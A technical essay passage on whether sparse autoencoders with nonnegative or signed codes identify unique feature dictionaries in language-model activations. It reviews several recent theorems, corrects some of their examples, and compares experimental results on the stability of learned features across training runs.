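The autoencoder theorem assumes that the data have more dimensions than there are sources, and that the columns of W are linearly independent. Without independent columns, G has no inverse and F is undefined. The encoder would also fail, because different values of the sources could produce the same data point. Tatli and Erdogan also assume linearly independent atoms, so neither result applies to an overcomplete dictionary.

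## Do the theorems reach the ReLU codes of sparse autoencoders?

A sparse autoencoder adds an encoder and many more atoms to semi-NMF. Leaving out the offset, it fits

X ≈ WH, with H = ReLU(VX + b),

where V holds the encoder's weights and b holds its biases. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, likewise define the SAE as sparse coding restricted to ReLU codes, and note that its reconstructions lie in a cone.

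Most of the earlier theorems about learned dictionaries assume that the atoms are linearly independent and that r equals the rank of X, neither of which can be true of an overcomplete dictionary. They also require an exact fit or very little noise, but an SAE leaves part of the activations unexplained. Finally, they allow any code that satisfies the constraints, while an SAE can use only the codes its encoder computes.

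Restricting the codes in this way rules out some rival factorizations, but it also rules out the true one if no single layer of weights, biases and ReLUs can compute the true codes. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this problem in their recovery theorem by assuming an ideal sparse decoder, and they discuss separately how the trained encoder falls short of that ideal.

### What the sign constraint rules out

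If 4,096 atoms point in independent random directions in 768 dimensions, then by Wendel's formula the chance that they all lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin is about 2^(−1251), or roughly 10^(−377).

If random atoms don't all lie on one side of a plane through the origin, nonnegative codes can fit every vector, as we saw for known dictionaries. The sign constraint alone therefore rules out no vectors, so any restriction must come from the limit on active atoms or from the encoder.

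A trained dictionary isn't random, and its atoms might share a common direction. A linear program can check this by maximizing the smallest inner product hᵀwᵢ over vectors h with entries between −1 and 1. If the maximum is positive, all the atoms lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. Otherwise the maximum is zero, and some nonnegative combination of the atoms, with weights not all zero, sums to zero. A second linear program can check whether the atoms can sum to zero when every weight is at least 1. If they can, and they span the space, the sign constraint again excludes nothing.

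### One feature at a time

*On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE with no biases, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. With a learned dictionary U, the SAE encodes a data point x as ReLU(Uᵀx) and reconstructs it as U ReLU(Uᵀx). The data are x = Wh, where W has n unit-length atoms and the entries of h are independent, nonnegative and each zero with probability S. The main result concerns the limit as S approaches 1.

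In this limit, almost every nonzero data point uses a single atom. If U = W, the data point wᵢ has code entries ReLU(wⱼᵀwᵢ). The ith entry is 1, and the others are zero as long as no two atoms have a positive inner product. The SAE then recovers both the code and the data point. When some atoms have positive inner products with each other, a plain ReLU also activates the wrong units, but a TopK step that keeps only the largest entry still recovers both.

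This is an extreme form of separability, because every nonzero data point is a pure example of some atom, and one could find the atoms by grouping data points that have the same direction. For 99 percent of the nonzero data points to be pure, the average number of active features per data point would have to be about 0.02, so about 98 percent of all data points would be zero. Such data are very different from the data that SAEs with 64 active units are meant for.

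The condition on inner products is also restrictive, because at most 2m atoms in m dimensions can satisfy it. Removing one atom's direction from all the others keeps their inner products nonpositive and reduces at most one of them to zero, an exact opposite of the removed atom. Each dimension therefore accounts for at most two atoms. In 768 dimensions the limit is 1,536 atoms, far below 4,096. Cui and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. Their SAE's units responded to fewer features each as sparsity increased, so sparsity helped even where the ReLU result didn't apply.

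If the condition fails, training can lead to the wrong dictionary. Suppose two true atoms, w₁ and w₂, lie in the plane 60 degrees apart. An SAE that uses these atoms with U = W reconstructs w₁ as w₁ + ½w₂. But if it instead uses two perpendicular atoms with w₁ and w₂ between them, it reconstructs all the data exactly.

Even when the condition holds, the dictionary may not be unique. Cui and colleagues state that W is the only best dictionary for an SAE with n units. However, their proof works out only the 2 by 2 identity matrix and then asserts the result for every dictionary. It fails for three atoms in the plane at 120 degrees to one another, which add up to zero. Let the learned atoms be uᵢ = −√2 wᵢ. The inner products of w₁ with u₁, u₂ and u₃ are −√2, 1/√2 and 1/√2. The ReLU turns off the first unit, and the reconstruction is

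(u₂ + u₃)/√2 = −(w₂ + w₃) = w₁.

Every learned atom points in the opposite direction to a true one, yet the SAE exactly reconstructs every data point that uses a single atom. It needs two active units for each of these points where the true dictionary needs one, so allowing only one active unit would rule out this solution. Cui and colleagues consider sparsity penalties unnecessary, but without one, only the rare data points that use several atoms can distinguish the two dictionaries. On points that use two atoms, the wrong dictionary's squared error is four times the true dictionary's.

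### Is extreme sparsity necessary?

An early version of the paper called three conditions both necessary and sufficient: extremely sparse features, a sparse activation function such as ReLU, and enough units. Its example for the first condition has the atoms (1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) and the true code (1,1,0). The paper gives the recovered code as (1,0,0), but this is an arithmetic error. The inner products are 1, 1 and −1, so the ReLU returns the true code. The code (0,1,1) does fail, because its two atoms cancel. Recovery with this dictionary therefore fails when the two opposite atoms are active together, regardless of how often the first atom is active.

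With m perpendicular atoms and m units, extreme sparsity isn't needed for uniqueness either. Suppose each feature is sometimes zero and otherwise varies continuously. When all the features are active, exact reconstruction requires every unit to be active and U to be orthogonal. The codes of all the other data points must also be nonnegative, so by Plumbley's theorem U equals W up to order. Without the ReLU, every rotation of the atoms would fit equally well. Nonnegativity therefore makes the dictionary identifiable here, but the dictionary isn't overcomplete.

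A later version of the paper concludes that SAEs only approximate the true features at realistic sparsity. It describes two kinds of error, shrinking and vanishing, and both occur with the three atoms at 120 degrees. If the true code is (1, 0.4, 0), the inner products with the atoms are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the ReLU code is (0.8, 0, 0), where the first feature has shrunk and the second has vanished.

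The paper's smallest example shows most clearly what the ReLU contributes. Two features share one dimension, with atoms 1 and −1, so the data point is h₁ − h₂. If the features never appear together, two ReLU units separate them, one responding to positive values and the other to negative values. With signed codes, a single atom can represent both features, one with positive weights and the other with negative weights. Sparsity doesn't favor the code that separates them, because for each data point both codes use one active atom with the same absolute weight.

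Cui and colleagues use this example to argue that a penalty on absolute weights can't replace the ReLU. Their printed solution has two weights of equal size, but concentrating the weight on one unit gives the same fit with a smaller penalty. Their conclusion still holds if the data contain both features, because that unit then responds to both.

### Features that appear together

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a theorem that allows several active features and more atoms than dimensions. The codes are nonnegative and have length one. With n atoms, the theorem requires that:

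- Each data point uses at most s atoms, where s stays fixed as n grows.
- The average weight of an atom, over the data points that use it, doesn't shrink towards zero.
- Among the data points that use one atom, the share that also use any particular other atom is far below n^(−1/2).
- The cosine between any two different atoms tends to zero.

If two exact factorizations of the same data satisfy these conditions, their atoms match up to an error that tends to zero. The definition of a match allows feature splitting, where several atoms of one dictionary combine with positive weights to give one atom of the other.

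The proof averages all the data points that use atom i. The weights of atom i are positive, so they add up to a substantial contribution. If the largest co-occurrence share is ρ, every other atom contributes at most ρ to the average. Because the atoms are nearly perpendicular, these other contributions together have a squared length of at most about nρ², plus a small error. This is negligible when ρ is far below n^(−1/2), so the average then points almost exactly along wᵢ.

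The conditions rule out splitting. Both factorizations must satisfy them, so the proof still works if we swap the two, and neither dictionary can have more atoms than the other. If an atom split into two nearly perpendicular pieces, both pieces would have to appear whenever the atom did, which the limit on co-occurrence forbids. So if a trained SAE shows splitting, either one of the conditions has failed or the fit isn't exact.

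Chen and colleagues say that nonnegativity removes the ambiguity about each atom's sign, but their proof also uses it to keep atoms from canceling out when data points are averaged. If the weights of atom i were equally often 1 and −1, the atom would cancel out of the average. Multiplying each data point by the sign of its weight on atom i before averaging easily repairs this step.

The proof also uses nonnegativity to show that different true atoms correspond to separate groups of rival atoms. If two lists of nonnegative weights both put large weight on the same rival atom, their inner product must be large. This step fails for signed codes, since lists such as (1,1) and (1,−1) can overlap completely and still have an inner product of zero. The example doesn't disprove the theorem for signed codes, because such a rival would use its two atoms together in the same data points, which the co-occurrence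 condition excludes. The theorem therefore probably holds for signed codes too, except that the sign of each atom would remain unknown.

The co-occurrence condition is demanding. For 4,096 atoms, n^(−1/2) is 1.56 percent, and co-occurrence is supposed to stay far below that threshold. But if each data point used 64 atoms chosen at random, the points that used one atom would also use any other given atom 1.54 percent of the time, so chance alone would bring co-occurrence almost to the threshold.

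Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on synthetic data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three active features per data point and an SAE with 2,048 units. The share of features the SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached n^(−1/2), or 1 in 16. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment used only one training method and one value of n, so it can't show whether the threshold changes with n as predicted, or whether the missed features were unidentifiable or merely hard to find.

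They also prove that a simplified version of their training method finds all the atoms if the atoms are random and the features are about equally common. When the s active weights in each code are equal, the proof needs roughly n(1/p)ˢ units, where n is the number of features and p is the share of data points on which a unit fires. With p = 0.01 and s = 3, that is about a million units per feature, whereas the experiment used eight.

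### Zero error with the wrong atoms

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) returns to the limit of extreme sparsity but lets the encoder and decoder have different weights. In this limit, the error depends only on how well the SAE reconstructs each atom wᵢ by itself, and it is zero exactly when the decoder turns the code of every wᵢ back into wᵢ. In an example with four features, the paper reports a solution that has almost no error, but none of its atoms match the true ones.

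They attribute such solutions to having more units than features, but these solutions can also occur when the numbers are equal. Suppose the true atoms are (1,0) and (0,1), and the encoder multiplies each data point by B = [[2,1],[1,2]]. The true codes h are nonnegative, so Bh is nonnegative and the ReLU changes nothing. A decoder equal to B⁻¹ then reconstructs all the data exactly, whether or not the features are sparse, but its atoms point in the wrong directions, (2,−1) and (−1,2). This is the ambiguity of semi-NMF, and an SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights can learn such a solution. Keeping only the largest entry of each code would exclude this one, because it needs two units to represent one feature.

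The experiments of Tang and colleagues also suggest that recovering the features depends largely on sparsity. They generated data from 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about ten active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 units. The plain ReLU version had 2,787 active units on average and recovered none of the features. The TopK version had 54 active units and recovered 84.9 percent. The ReLU codes were nonnegative, but this didn't help when so many units were active. A stronger sparsity penalty might have improved the ReLU version, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two activation functions.

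Training can also stop before it reaches the smallest error. In another example, the two features are (1,0) and (0,1), and only one of two units may be active at a time. The first unit responds to both features and has the atom (½,½), while the second never responds. Training can get trapped here because, as long as the same unit stays active, changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce the error. Tang and colleagues prove that a similar trap exists for every way of dividing the features among units that an encoder can produce, if at least one unit gets several features. Better solutions exist outside these traps, so failing to find them is a separate problem from uniqueness. But two training runs that end in different traps would still return different dictionaries.

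### Identifying signed codes

Sparse codes can identify an overcomplete dictionary without any sign constraint. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general theorem about which assumptions make features identifiable. A transformation of the true codes gives a valid rival only if the new codes satisfy the assumptions about codes and some allowed decoder reproduces the same data from them. If only reordering and rescaling meet both conditions, the features are identifiable. In an exact NMF with r equal to the rank, the transformation is multiplication by B⁻¹, and the two conditions are that B⁻¹H and WB are nonnegative.

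The theorem requires different codes to produce different distributions of data, and it covers some kinds of noise. Squires and Ravikumar use it to derive a version of a classic sparse coding result. Suppose the codes have at most s nonzero entries of either sign, their distribution covers all such codes, and any 2s atoms are linearly independent. Then the dictionary is unique up to reordering its atoms and rescaling each by a nonzero factor.

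The geometry resembles that of the earlier method of intersecting faces. Each set of s atoms spans a subspace that contains many data points, and any other dictionary that fits the data must account for the same subspaces. If two of these subspaces share just one atom, they intersect only in the line through that atom, so the data determine the line. Random atoms in 768 dimensions satisfy the independence condition for s up to 384, however many atoms there are.

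The same argument works if the codes are also nonnegative. With this much data, the only thing nonnegativity adds is that it also determines each atom's sign, meaning which way the atom points along its line.

No real data set could contain every combination, since there are about 10¹⁴² ways to choose 64 atoms from 4,096. Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce the independence condition, although Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking for identifiability after training. They leave open how to account for restrictions on the encoder, so the theorem doesn't establish that an SAE with a single ReLU layer can compute the codes that the theorem identifies.

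## Which features can a nonnegative sparse dictionary not keep apart?

Squires and Ravikumar's theorem assumes that the data include every small combination of features, but real data don't include them all. For example, a labrador is always a dog, so a feature for labradors may never appear without the feature for dogs.

### The missing ray

Suppose the atoms for "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular unit vectors d₁ and d₂. A labrador then gives the data point d₁ + d₂ and any other dog gives d₁, but no data point is d₂ alone.

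The true atoms form a 90-degree wedge, but the data occupy only the 45 degrees between d₁ and d₁ + d₂. A dictionary with atoms d₁ and (d₁ + d₂)/√2 therefore fits the data equally well with nonnegative codes, and its cone is the smallest that contains the data. This is the exchange between atoms described earlier, which is possible whenever one code row's support lies inside another's. The scattering condition also fails, because the facet where the "dog" code is zero contains no data other than the origin.

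Sparsity selects the wrong dictionary here. With the true atoms, a labrador has the code (1, 1), which uses two atoms and sums to 2. With the rival atoms, its code is (0, √2), which uses one atom and sums to about 1.41. For other dogs, the number of atoms used and the sum are the same with either dictionary.

Allowing signed codes doesn't prevent this failure. By the triangle inequality, the absolute weights on unit-length atoms sum to at least the length of the data point, and the rival dictionary reaches this minimum for both kinds of dog. Restricting the encoder to a ReLU doesn't help either, because ReLU((d₁ − d₂)ᵀx) and ReLU(√2 d₂ᵀx) are exactly the rival codes.

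SAE researchers call this feature absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives the example of a unit for words starting with S that doesn't fire on the word "short", because another atom already covers that word. Absorption can also be partial. For the data point d₁ + ½d₂, the rival code is (0.5, 0.71), so the "dog" unit fires at half strength. The rival code sums to 1.21, compared with 1.5 for the true code.

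If every dog in the data belongs to one of k breeds, no data point contains the general "dog" direction d₁ alone. A dictionary can then reproduce all the dog data with k atoms, one per breed, whereas adding a "dog" atom would bring the total to k + 1 and give a higher loss. Dorrell cites an example of this effect, called feature splitting, in which larger SAEs replaced a small SAE's "base64" feature with separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. So a network may represent dogs in general even if its SAE has no general "dog" unit.

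### A condition on every optimal dictionary

Dorrell derives both effects from a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. The problem is to choose unit-length atoms W, an offset b and nonnegative codes z that minimise the average of

‖x − Wz − b‖² + 2λ(z₁ + … + zᵣ),

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The codes don't have to come from an encoder.

For two atoms at an angle θ, a small exchange shows where the condition comes from.

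1. Subtract εzⱼ from zₖ, and replace wⱼ with wⱼ + εwₖ. The reconstruction stays the same.
2. If m is the average of zⱼ, the subtraction lowers the average sum of the codes by εm. The new atom is longer by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ, so returning it to unit length raises the sum by εm cos θ. The net saving is εm(1 − cos θ).
3. However, zₖ is now negative wherever it was zero and zⱼ was active. Let M be the largest value of zⱼ among the data points with zₖ = 0. Adding εM to zₖ everywhere removes the negative values, and a change in b cancels the effect on the reconstruction. This costs εM.

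The original dictionary can therefore be optimal only if

M ≥ m(1 − cos θ).

When k is "dog" and j is "labrador", M is zero. The condition then fails at every angle, unless the two atoms are identical.

The full condition covers exchanges with all the atoms at once. We first divide each row of codes by its average. Then, for each atom k, the vector with entries 1 − cos θₖⱼ must lie in the convex hull of the rescaled codes of the data points that don't use atom k. Dorrell uses an equivalent form that subtracts 1 from every coordinate, so the vector with entries −cos θₖⱼ must lie in the convex hull of the shifted codes.

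Independent sparse features satisfy this condition because each takes its full range of values while any other is off. Mutually exclusive features with perpendicular atoms also satisfy it if all of them are sometimes off together. Splitting and absorption are stable because both turn a hierarchy into exclusive features. Two features that are never off together can fail the condition if their atoms point in similar directions.

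Features that the dictionary leaves out can also change the atoms it contains. If an SAE has a "dog" atom but no "labrador" atom, and labradors never appear without dogs, the optimal "dog" atom must tilt towards the labrador direction d₂, even if the two true directions are perpendicular. But a missing feature that varies widely while the "dog" unit is off can stay in the reconstruction error without affecting that atom.

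These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They rule out small improvements, but a dictionary that meets them may still be far from the best one.

### Tests on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 units for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The test used 65,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used in training. About 3,700 units fired on more than 0.5 percent of the tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these units violated the condition, and neither did any of the larger sets tested, which had up to 100 units.

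Applying the same SAE to other layers did produce violations:

| Layer | Share of variance unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

In every violating pair, one unit (the child) fired only when the other (the parent) did. At layer 6, the same parent was in 18 of the 22 pairs. It fired on every token in the first 40 positions of a text, so other units that respond only to early tokens became its children. At layer 8, this unit fired on between 6 and 38 percent of tokens at each of those positions.

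Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One parent, a unit that responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé", fired so widely in French that a unit for words like "as" never fired without it. In code, a unit for stray spaces became the parent of a unit that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary text.

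The pairwise test is lenient, though. A unit that fires on 1 percent of tokens has an average activation of about one hundredth of its usual active value. Firing without the parent on a single token, at a fiftieth of its usual strength, is enough for it to pass at any angle. In practice the test detects little except strict hierarchies.

A pair can pass in this way without being stable. At an exact optimum, data point i has weight (1 − eᵢ/λ)/N in the convex combination, where eᵢ is its error along atom k and N is the number of data points. Suppose the atoms are perpendicular and the child fires without the parent on only one token, at its usual strength. That token needs a weight of 0.01, so its error must be about −650λ, or about −1,500 at this SAE's typical λ of 2.3. The errors have a standard deviation of only about 3, even along their largest principal direction.

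The test also missed some mismatches that are visible in the reconstruction error. At layers 7 and 9, the unexplained variance was about twice that at layer 8, but no pair violated the condition. The theory also assumes ideal codes, so a trained SAE could violate the condition and still be the best that its encoder allows.

### Pairs of opposite atoms

Some SAE units are dense, firing on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these units in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B and found that they tend to come in antipodal pairs, with nearly opposite atoms and nearly opposite encoder weights. They scored each unit by multiplying the cosine between its atom and another unit's atom by the cosine between the two units' encoder weights, then taking the highest product over all other units. Most units that fired on more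 than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and with TopK. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two units in a pair never fire together.

Dense units seem to reflect structure in the activations rather than an accident of training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense atoms from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned far fewer dense units. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary atoms did not have this effect. Some dense units track a token's position in its sentence or text, which the network may need at every token. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues similarly hypothesise that a low-dimensional dense component of the activations produces many of these units.

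To explain the pairs, Dorrell solves the problem for one-dimensional data. Suppose the values are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7, and ignore the small errors that a weak penalty allows. With atoms 1 and −1, each data point's penalty is its distance from the offset b. If b = 0, one unit is enough and the total penalty is 10. If b = 1, the median, each direction needs its own unit, but the total falls to 9. Further units don't help, even for the distant point at 7, because they can only point in the same two directions.

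The median minimizes total distance. If more than half the data are at one end of the range, the median is there too, and one unit is enough. Otherwise the optimal code uses an antipodal pair, with each member active at most half the time, which is consistent with the observed upper limit of about 50 percent.

With signed codes, one unit can represent both directions with the same loss. Dorrell reports that the pairs Sun and colleagues found disappeared with an activation that keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes this activation for two-way features.

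The threshold of one half depends on the penalty. *Convex Efficient Coding* analyses a similar split in the retina, where ON neurons signal increases in a quantity and OFF neurons signal decreases. With squared penalties on activity and weights, one channel is enough for a nonnegative variable I if

P(I = 0) > (average of I)² / (average of I²).

For a variable that is always 0 or 1, this again means that it must be zero more than half the time. The threshold falls to 3/7, or about 43 percent, if the nonzero values are instead uniform between 0 and 1, and to one third if they are exponentially distributed. The best offset under the linear penalty depends on how many data points lie on each side of it, while under the squared penalty it also depends on how far away they are.

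An antipodal pair could represent either one two-way variable or two features that never appear together. In the example from Cui and colleagues, two separate features with opposite atoms produced the same geometry as a two-way variable. The text that activates each unit may not settle the question either. Sun and colleagues describe a pair that switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and press conferences in another.

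Dense features are also hard to separate from one another. Sun and colleagues warn that dense units are active together so often that their atoms may span the right subspace without matching the true directions in it. This fits the finding in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that SAEs with different random starts learn the same dense subspace but not the same dense units.

### One atom for every ray

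With enough atoms, even independent features merge. Suppose "red" and "car" are independent and have perpendicular unit atoms. A red car has an L1 penalty of 2 with these atoms, but only √2 with an extra atom for red cars. A wider dictionary therefore has a lower penalty than the true dictionary, even though the true one satisfies the first-order condition.

The same holds for any data point that uses atoms in different directions, because a single atom pointing from b to the reconstructed point would have a smaller sparsity penalty. Dorrell therefore concludes that when the number of atoms is unlimited, the best dictionary has one atom for each ray from b that contains data. If b is zero, 20 independent on/off features with linearly independent atoms can produce 1,048,575 rays. The atoms then represent combinations of features instead of the features themselves. With signed codes, opposite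 rays could share an atom, but a single atom would still represent each combination.

The number of rays depends on the offset b. For a very small λ, the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 units on data arranged in a cross. The offset settled at the centre, and only four units were active, one for each arm.

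A larger λ reduces the number of atoms needed, because data points within a distance λ of b have the zero code. If a solution is locally optimal and no reconstruction error is longer than λ, adding atoms can't improve it. This result relies on the penalty on the sum of the codes. Using one atom instead of two doesn't lower the loss of a TopK SAE without that penalty, as long as the data point stays within the limit on active units.

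## Do trained autoencoders with nonnegative codes agree with each other more?

If the constraints on an SAE left only one possible dictionary, two training runs with different random starting points (seeds) would return the same atoms in a different order. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that often fewer than half of an SAE's features stay the same from one seed to another. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. If two runs disagree, at most one of them can be right. Two runs that agree could still both be wrong, for example if both replace "labrador" with the same blend of "dog" and "labrador".

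Paulo and Belrose measured this instability, as did Song and colleagues in a separate study. Both groups varied the initial weights, kept the data order fixed, and scored how well two dictionaries agreed by pairing similar atoms. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) describe in *Ablating Archetypes* how the two groups' results differ. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent.

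Paulo and Belrose suggested that dead units, which almost never fire, may explain part of the difference. A dead unit gets little training, so its atom stays near its random starting direction and matches no atom in the other run. If a fifth of the units in each run were dead and all the others matched perfectly, the average similarity would be only a little above 0.8. Both kinds of SAE have nonnegative codes, so resolving this dispute wouldn't show whether the sign constraint increases agreement.

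Song and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Their argument, as summarised in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025), is that if a TopK SAE reconstructs its data exactly from k active units, any 2k of its dictionary atoms must be linearly independent, which makes the features unique. With ReLU codes, exact reconstruction does not guarantee this independence. In one dimension, the atoms 1 and −1 reconstruct every nonzero number exactly with one active unit, but they are linearly dependent.

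Training can also miss features that are identifiable. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 data points from 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, combining five atoms with positive weights for each point. If the dictionary were known, then by Donoho and Tanner's formula a typical code of this kind would be the only nonnegative code that reproduces its data point, even without a limit on active units. Yet the atoms learned in ten runs of an ordinary SAE had an average similarity of only 0.57 across runs and 0.48 with the true atoms. A variant that ranks its units in a fixed order raised these figures to 0.66 and 0.81. In the uniqueness theorem for this variant, nonnegativity only fixes the sign of each atom.

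### Signed codes against nonnegative codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello compare nonnegative and signed codes more directly in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 4,096 units, 40 of them active at a time, on 768-dimensional activations from the small language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. They trained one version with TopK and another with AbsTopK, which allows signed codes.

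For each pair of runs, they matched the atoms one to one and averaged the absolute cosines. They compared the codes using the same matching. The overlap is the number of units active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. The code difference is the distance between the two codes, relative to their average length.

| Activations | Codes | Atom similarity | Overlap of active units | Code difference | Reconstruction error |
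|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Nonnegative | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.166 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.177 |
| DINOv2 | Nonnegative | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.217 |
| DINOv2 | Signed | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.235 |

On the language model, the runs with nonnegative codes agreed less. Their overlap of 0.398 corresponds to about 23 shared units out of 40, while the other runs' overlap of 0.631 corresponds to about 31. On the image model, about 27 units are shared with or without nonnegative codes. Even the higher atom similarities allow real differences, since a cosine of 0.873 means an angle of 29 degrees.

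Nelson and colleagues also trained a signed version with a penalty on overlap between atoms and an encoder that refines the code in several steps. It had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, 0.148, but showed less agreement than the nonnegative SAE, with lower atom similarity (0.797) and lower overlap (0.375).

### What else differed

Since one signed atom can replace an antipodal pair, AbsTopK had up to twice the capacity with the same number of units. On real activations, reconstruction error was still slightly higher with signed codes than with nonnegative ones. The extra capacity could nevertheless have affected agreement, because a dictionary with too few atoms must leave some features out, and different runs may leave out different ones.

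Signed codes can also score well on overlap more easily, because the score depends only on whether a signed unit is active, whereas nonnegative codes that split one axis between two units must also agree on the direction. This can't explain the whole gain on Pythia, because the code difference, which takes signs into account, fell by more than half.

Antipodal pairs cause a further problem if the matching ignores signs, as it must for signed codes. It could then match a nonnegative unit with the opposite member of the corresponding pair in the other run. The atoms would appear to agree perfectly, but the matched units would never fire on the same input.

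Capacity matters most in the synthetic experiments. Nelson and colleagues generated data from 4,096 random atoms, with positive and negative weights equally likely. Atom similarity between runs was 0.606 for TopK and 0.935 for AbsTopK. But nonnegative codes need 8,192 atoms to represent these data, and the TopK SAE had only 4,096.

Suppose each TopK run had perfectly learned a random half of the 8,192 directions. A run would have both directions of a given true atom with probability ¼, one with probability ½, and neither with probability ¼. If signs are ignored, two such runs could match 62.5 percent of their atoms exactly. The rest would barely match, so the runs' similarity would be only slightly above 0.625. The shortage of atoms could therefore account for nearly all of the disagreement. The experiment shows that nonnegative codes fit signed data badly, but it does not show that they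 are less stable when they fit the data.

### Agreeing on atoms but not on codes

The same synthetic data show why atoms and codes need separate scores. With AbsTopK, the atoms matched at 0.935, but the overlap of active units was only 0.487. When Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoders and computed the codes from the learned dictionaries by orthogonal matching pursuit, the overlap rose to 0.914, so the one-layer encoder caused most of the disagreement. On Pythia, however, the overlap was higher with the encoders (0.631) than with matching pursuit (0.398).

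Orthogonal matching pursuit normally allows negative weights, so it isn't a fair test of a dictionary trained for nonnegative codes. If weights can have either sign, two opposite atoms fit a data point equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Nonnegative least squares with a limit on active units would avoid this ambiguity.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that agreement on atoms doesn't guarantee agreement on codes. They construct a dictionary where, for every continuous encoder that uses the atoms in a certain plane, another encoder gives the same reconstructions with different active units. With two active units, for instance, the atoms could point along (1,0), (0,1), (2,1) and (1,2). The first two span the plane, and so do the last two, so either pair can code any point.

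The proof allows the rival codes to have negative entries. For example, (1,0) is ⅔ of (2,1) minus ⅓ of (1,2), and nonnegativity rules out this code. But (3,3) still has two nonnegative codes, because it is both three times the sum of the outer vectors and the sum of the inner vectors, (2,1) and (1,2). Requiring nonnegative codes therefore reduces the ambiguity in this example but doesn't remove it.

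### When two runs must nearly agree

A second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must return nearly the same atoms and codes. The main ones are:

- For any two inputs, the atoms that either input uses are far enough from linear dependence. Combining them with any weights gives a vector whose squared length differs from that of the weights by at most a fraction δ < 1.
- For every atom, some two inputs share that atom and no other.
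- The codes that use a given set of atoms vary in every direction.
- Both SAEs reconstruct every input to within a small enough error ε.

The atoms and codes then match, apart from order and sign, with differences at most proportional to ε. The proof first matches the subspaces that the two SAEs use, then finds each atom where two subspaces intersect, much as Ge and Zou intersected faces. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about the variety of the codes was too weak and replaced it.

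This theorem allows nonnegative codes, which also determine the sign of each atom if ε is small enough. But an antipodal pair violates the first condition, because equal amounts of its two atoms cancel. The condition fails even if the two units never fire together, since it combines the atoms used by two different inputs. Replacing each pair with one signed atom removes this violation, which is a good reason to use signed codes when applying the theorem, but it doesn't show that the nonnegative dictionary was ambiguous.

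The theorem also does not explain the results on real activations. With 40 active units and inputs of length one, it requires ε to be below about 0.007, but the typical error of the Pythia SAEs was about 0.4.

### The case for signed codes

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu argue in *AbsTopK* that the sign constraint is optional in the encoder. One way to find a sparse code is to start from zero, take a step that reduces the squared error, and then apply a rule that enforces sparsity. They show that doing this once, with learned weights, gives the ReLU and TopK encoders if the rule also forbids negative entries. Removing only that restriction from TopK gives AbsTopK.

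They consider nonnegativity harmful because it splits a concept with two opposite sides between two units. In their example, a single AbsTopK unit is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They compared SAEs on four language models, and AbsTopK had lower reconstruction errors than TopK at most sparsity levels.

AbsTopK also did somewhat better at steering, or changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations. In the 18th layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3, while TopK raised it to 78.2. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK. These results measure usefulness, so they don't show whether separate runs find the same features.

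The two studies also disagree on some points. Nelson and colleagues found slightly higher reconstruction errors with AbsTopK, and suggest that the training procedures may account for this. The studies also got opposite results on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant cue stops using it when the units for that cue are set to zero. Zhu and colleagues report a clear advantage for AbsTopK, but Nelson and colleagues found that TopK did better on Pythia-160M, scoring 0.381 compared with 0.330 for AbsTopK.

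### The case for zero

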